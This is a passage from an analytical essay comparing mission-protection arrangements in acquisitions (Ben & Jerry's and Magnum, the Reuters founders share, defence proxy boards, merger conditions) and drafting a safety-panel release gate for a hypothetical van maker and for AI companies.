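In April 2000 Unilever, a large maker of food and household goods, agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company with a history of political activism, for $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later filed in court as an exhibit to his declaration (Cohen, 2022), set up a board of eleven. Seven independent directors would nominate their own successors, an investment company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two members, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive had the last seat. Although Unilever owned all the shares, it had to elect the independent directors' nominees, and it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors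 asked in writing.

Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority of directors could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever appointed the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors, and had the final say on the annual business plan. Ben & Jerry's also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, rising with inflation and ice cream sales. After ten years, it could stop giving if the work of its charitable foundation was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

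The founders had done well on the first two questions. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the independent directors, one of Unilever's lawyers said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." By their account, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, and the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. Unilever had its own reasons to accept such decisions, since cheaper ingredients could have damaged a premium brand.

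### The dispute with Unilever and Magnum

The relationship broke down after Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold rights to the brand in the region without the consent of the Ben & Jerry's board, and in July 2022 the independent directors sued. The two sides settled that December, with Unilever promising to respect the board's authority and make a series of charitable payments.

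The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board over it. They later alleged that Unilever had also blocked a post mentioning Donald Trump and forced out the chief executive for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

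In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a separate company, Magnum, which became Ben & Jerry's parent. Within ten days Magnum adopted new rules on who could be an independent director, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served. The limit disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum or Unilever. The plaintiffs say Magnum also refused a seat to a nominee whom its chief executive had welcomed days earlier.

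The directors regarded this as, in effect, removal without the written request the agreement required. Magnum maintained that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The agreement contains no term limit, which favours the directors. But it required them to follow Unilever's code of conduct, so the parent had some say over their behaviour from the start.

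### Who was allowed to sue

Much of the case depended on a clause near the end of the agreement, published as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, that lists which outsiders may enforce particular promises. Directors can sue over removals and appointments, as can a nominee who is refused a seat. The foundation can sue for a one-time payment of $5 million. The list omits the clauses on the social mission, the brand and yearly charitable giving. Only the companies that signed the agreement could enforce those clauses. After the sale, those companies were Unilever's American subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's, which the subsidiary owned.

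The directors argued that their authority would be an illusion if it depended on Unilever policing itself. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

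The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Two claims over missed settlement payments, worth $4.5 million in total, also survive, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The result closely follows the wording of the 2000 agreement. The directors kept a claim about board seats, which the agreement expressly let them enforce, but lost their claims about the mission those seats were meant to protect.

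Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they were about having "the right governance as per the merger agreement". *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They may protect the mission well, but they know how their predecessors lost their seats.

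The foundation had announced in July that it would suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it won in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation, according to Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026). The other founder, Jerry Greenfield, had resigned in protest. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December, according to the headline of Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026). He had told Fortune (2026) that someone fighting a much bigger opponent needs "to play in the court of public opinion instead".

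The board had real power for more than twenty years, far longer than any overseer at DeepMind lasted. One more sentence in the 2000 agreement, letting the independent directors enforce the mission and funding clauses, would have allowed a court to decide those claims on their merits. The directors might still have lost, because it is hard to prove that a company's historical social mission includes a statement about Gaza.

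### The Thomson Reuters founders share

The news agency Reuters used voting rights, rather than a promise, to protect its mission. In 1941 its owners adopted the Reuters Trust Principles, which commit the agency to remaining independent, unbiased and free from control by any single interest or faction. When Reuters listed on the stock market in 1984, it issued a single "founders share" to a separate company run by trustees. If somebody tried to take control against the trustees' wishes, that share could outvote all the others. Reuters also barred any shareholder from holding 15% or more.

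The main test came in 2007, when the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian information company controlled by the Thomson family, offered to buy Reuters. The family would own about 53% of the merged company, which conflicted with the principle against control by a single interest. The trustees could have refused, but they waived the limit for the family, which agreed in return to support the principles. The trustees also received a founders share in the merged company, Thomson Reuters. No public record shows them using the share to outvote a hostile buyer.

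The trustees arguably gave way on their most important rule. But unlike DeepMind's founders after their sale, they had something to bargain with, and they kept their power over any later buyer. They own the share, so they don't need anyone's permission to use it, and Thomson Reuters cannot change the share's rights without their consent. A committee that includes outsiders selects new trustees, although the company covers the trustees' costs.

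The share offers limited protection because it controls who may own Reuters but not what the owner does each day. It would not stop an owner from making deep cuts to the number of foreign correspondents. A similar share in a driverless-car company could block a reckless buyer, but it could not stop the company from launching cars recklessly.

An ordinary commercial contract protects Reuters's budget by guaranteeing the newsroom income from a customer, so it depends less on funding from its parent, Thomson Reuters. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business, later called Refinitiv, to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone. Refinitiv agreed to pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news for thirty years, or $9.75 billion in all before inflation. The London Stock Exchange's owner took on the contract when it bought Refinitiv in 2021.

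### Proxy boards and special security agreements

An American defence contractor needs a security clearance for its facilities to do classified work. If a foreign company buys the contractor, the Pentagon will not let the contractor keep that clearance unless the buyer accepts limits on its control.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps some seats on the contractor's board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The outside directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to either company. They sit on a committee that controls access to classified information. The British company BAE Systems runs its large American subsidiary under such an agreement.

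A proxy agreement is stricter. The parent gives its voting rights to government-approved American citizens, who run the contractor almost as if they owned it. The parent still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business, but it can't replace the proxy holders merely because it dislikes their decisions.

In 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF tried to buy the missile division of the American company LTV. It offered to accept a special security agreement, but the Pentagon wanted a proxy agreement because so much of the division's work was secret, and Thomson-CSF withdrew. The government had protected its interest before the sale, when refusing was easiest.

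These arrangements depend on active overseers, but even one with strong powers may attend only a few meetings a year and ask no difficult questions. Congress's auditors reported in 1996 that some trustees and proxy holders took little part in overseeing security, and that some had apparent conflicts of interest. In 2005 the auditors found that the Pentagon couldn't be sure its own supervision of contractors under these arrangements was adequate.

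Even so, defence agreements do better than the others on the last two questions. Ben & Jerry's directors had to persuade a judge that they were entitled to sue. If a contractor breaks its security agreement, the government can suspend its clearance or give its work to a competitor. The contractor may then lose most of its business, so the parent has a strong financial reason to comply even if nobody goes to court. The parent also can't amend the agreement without the government's consent.

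A government uses this power to protect its own interests, which may differ from the founders' goals. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI is an example. A founder who relies on the government to enforce these terms is trusting that future officials will share the company's aims.

### Conditions on mergers and permits

Regulators sometimes attach conditions when they approve a merger. In December 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, after Google promised not to use European users' health data for advertising for ten years. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can extend the promise by up to ten more years. It can also fine a company that breaks such a condition up to 10% of its worldwide sales. Google can't cancel this commitment, so it is far stronger than the promise Google made to DeepMind's founders. But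 the Commission imposed it because the data might have strengthened Google's position in advertising, and would have had much more trouble justifying a condition about safety testing.

The effect of a sale condition also depends on whether someone is willing to enforce it. In 1981 the British government allowed Rupert Murdoch to buy *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* on conditions that protected their editors from interference. About a year later Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, resigned under pressure from Murdoch, and the government did not act. It released Murdoch's company from the conditions in 2022.

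Many purchases of startups never reach this kind of review, because the rules often depend on a company's sales. Under the European Union's main test, at least two of the companies involved must each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. DeepMind had almost no sales when Google bought it. In the United States, the test depends first on the deal's price, with a threshold of roughly $130 million in 2026, but for deals below about half a billion dollars it also depends on the companies' sales and assets. A young company with a few dozen engineers and rented computers may be too small to trigger a review, however dangerous its product could become. Germany and Austria tried to catch such deals in 2017 by adding tests based on price.

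Permit conditions avoid this problem because they apply to what a company does, regardless of who owns it or what the buyer paid. A regulator can also tighten them as it learns more, as federal regulators could with Zoox's exemption. Driverless-car companies already hold permits that they can lose, but no American statute requires a general licence to release an AI model, so AI founders have to rely more heavily on the contract of sale.

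### Scoring DeepMind and Zoox

The table gives two points for strong protection, one for partial or uncertain protection and none for no protection.

| Question | Ben & Jerry's, 2000 | DeepMind, 2014 | Zoox, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | 2: independent directors chose their successors | 1: founders reportedly had seats, but the selection rules are secret | 0: no overseers |
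| What can they block? | 2: products, marketing and licensing | 1: uses of AGI, which didn't exist | 0: nothing |
| Who pays? | 1: the company, under a formula with an exit after ten years | 0: Google | 0: no protected budget |
| Who has standing? | 1: directors, but only over board seats | 1: DeepMind, which Google owns, and perhaps the founders | 0: nobody, as far as is known |
| Can the parent amend it? | 1: not the agreement, but it rewrote the eligibility rules | 0: probably, since Google controls both companies | 0: yes, at any time |
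| Total out of 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

DeepMind's score could change if Google published the contract. Zoox's zero reflects what Amazon promised, not how Amazon has behaved. High totals can also mislead. Ben & Jerry's scored 7 and still lost its board, because weak standing and a gap in the eligibility rules undid its strengths elsewhere.

### A stronger term

Suppose the founders of Larkway, the hypothetical van maker, wanted a term that avoided these weaknesses. In plain words, it might read as follows.

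1. Larkway will not run vans without a driver, or take them to a new city, a higher speed or worse weather, until a safety panel has approved the safety case for that use. The parent may not waive this rule alone. The panel must decide within 30 days of receiving a complete case, and must publish its reasons.
2. The panel has five members. A professional engineering body appoints three, Larkway's safety staff elect one and the parent appoints one. Each serves a single six-year term and may not work for or own shares in Larkway, the parent or a competitor. The parent may not add to these conditions.
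3. Before the sale closes, the parent pays three years of the panel's and the safety department's budgets into an account that an independent trustee controls. It tops up the account every year, and the budgets rise with the number of miles the vans drive.
4. Any employee or panel member may report a safety concern to a regulator without asking or telling the company. No confidentiality agreement applies to such a report.
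5. An independent foundation signs the contract and may enforce every part of it. It may ask a court to stop a launch that breaks these terms, and the parent pays its reasonable legal costs if it sues in good faith.
6. These terms bind anyone who later buys Larkway or its driving technology, and they apply if the parent moves that technology into another driverless vehicle. The parent may change them only with the consent of both the panel and the foundation.

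An AI company would need a different first clause. The gate could apply to any model that reaches an agreed level of danger in testing, for example by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. It should cover public releases, use inside the parent's own products, and use on customers' private servers. Otherwise, the parent could deploy the model where the panel could not see it.

The second clause gives outsiders a majority and closes the gap Magnum used. The fifth is based on Ben & Jerry's agreement, which made Unilever pay the legal costs of two named people who could enforce its promises to employees. The founders hadn't extended that arrangement to the mission.

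Larkway could strengthen the term further by asking its regulator to make the panel's approval a condition of its permit. Breaking the contract would then put the permit at risk, so the parent would face pressure similar to a defence contractor's.

No contract term can force a parent company to keep an unprofitable business open or stop engineers from taking jobs elsewhere. To cover a licence-and-hire deal, the founders would have to apply the same release gate to every licence of the technology.

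### Objections

The panel could lead to deaths by delaying a product that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose Larkway has 1,000 vans that would each drive 50,000 miles a year. At the average American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance would cause 0.6 deaths a year. If the vans are half as deadly, a three-month delay means 0.075 more deaths on average. If they are twice as deadly, launching them adds 0.15 deaths every three months until somebody notices.

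If Larkway would notice the fault within three months anyway, a review that reliably found it would save lives only if the chance of the bad case was above one in three. If the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for a year, that threshold falls to one in nine. Delay is therefore easiest to justify for faults that are hard to detect after launch, and the 30-day limit reduces the harm from delay in other cases. The same calculation would support a quick decision on a small software update that fixes a known danger.

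Overseers can also behave badly, and a parent that can't remove them may have no remedy. Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and no court has decided who is right. The accusation shows why a contract needs a fair way to remove someone for misconduct. Under Larkway's term, a court or the body that appointed a member could remove that member, but the parent couldn't. Fixed terms of office and published reasons would help too. The panel still wouldn't be accountable to the public as a regulator is, and a professional body may become too friendly with the industry that employs its members.

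Price is probably the greatest practical obstacle to these terms. If a buyer expects a term to cost it $40 million in delays and lost control, it may offer $40 million less. If the founders own a quarter of the company and investors own the rest, protecting the founders' principles would cost the founders $10 million and the investors $30 million. Directors who sell control of a Delaware company for cash must generally seek the best price for the stockholders, so investors could challenge a board that accepted less. Founders would do better to agree on the term with investors when they first raise money, before a large offer is at stake.

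The discount may be smaller than a buyer claims. An investor in Magnum told Reuters that Ben & Jerry's social mission "is the brand equity", according to Fortune, so a parent that dismantles a mission can damage what it paid for. This applies to a safety company only if customers choose it for its caution. A bank buying AI tests might, but most people ordering a delivery won't check who reviewed the van's safety case.

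Finally, rules written at the time of a sale can become outdated. For example, a list of dangerous AI capabilities could omit the one that matters most ten years later. Larkway's first clause is meant to avoid this by requiring a safety case for each new use instead of naming particular tests. Vague terms stay relevant longer but are harder to enforce. Ben & Jerry's directors would have faced this difficulty if the judge had let them argue about the meaning of their mission.

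Larkway and its parent could agree to review the rules every three years, but they would also have to decide what happens if the review ends in disagreement. If the old rules lapse, the parent can get rid of them by refusing every proposal. If the old rules stay in force, the panel can hold the company to an outdated test. Keeping the old rules is the safer default for a product that can kill people, provided the panel can approve a better test without rewriting the contract.
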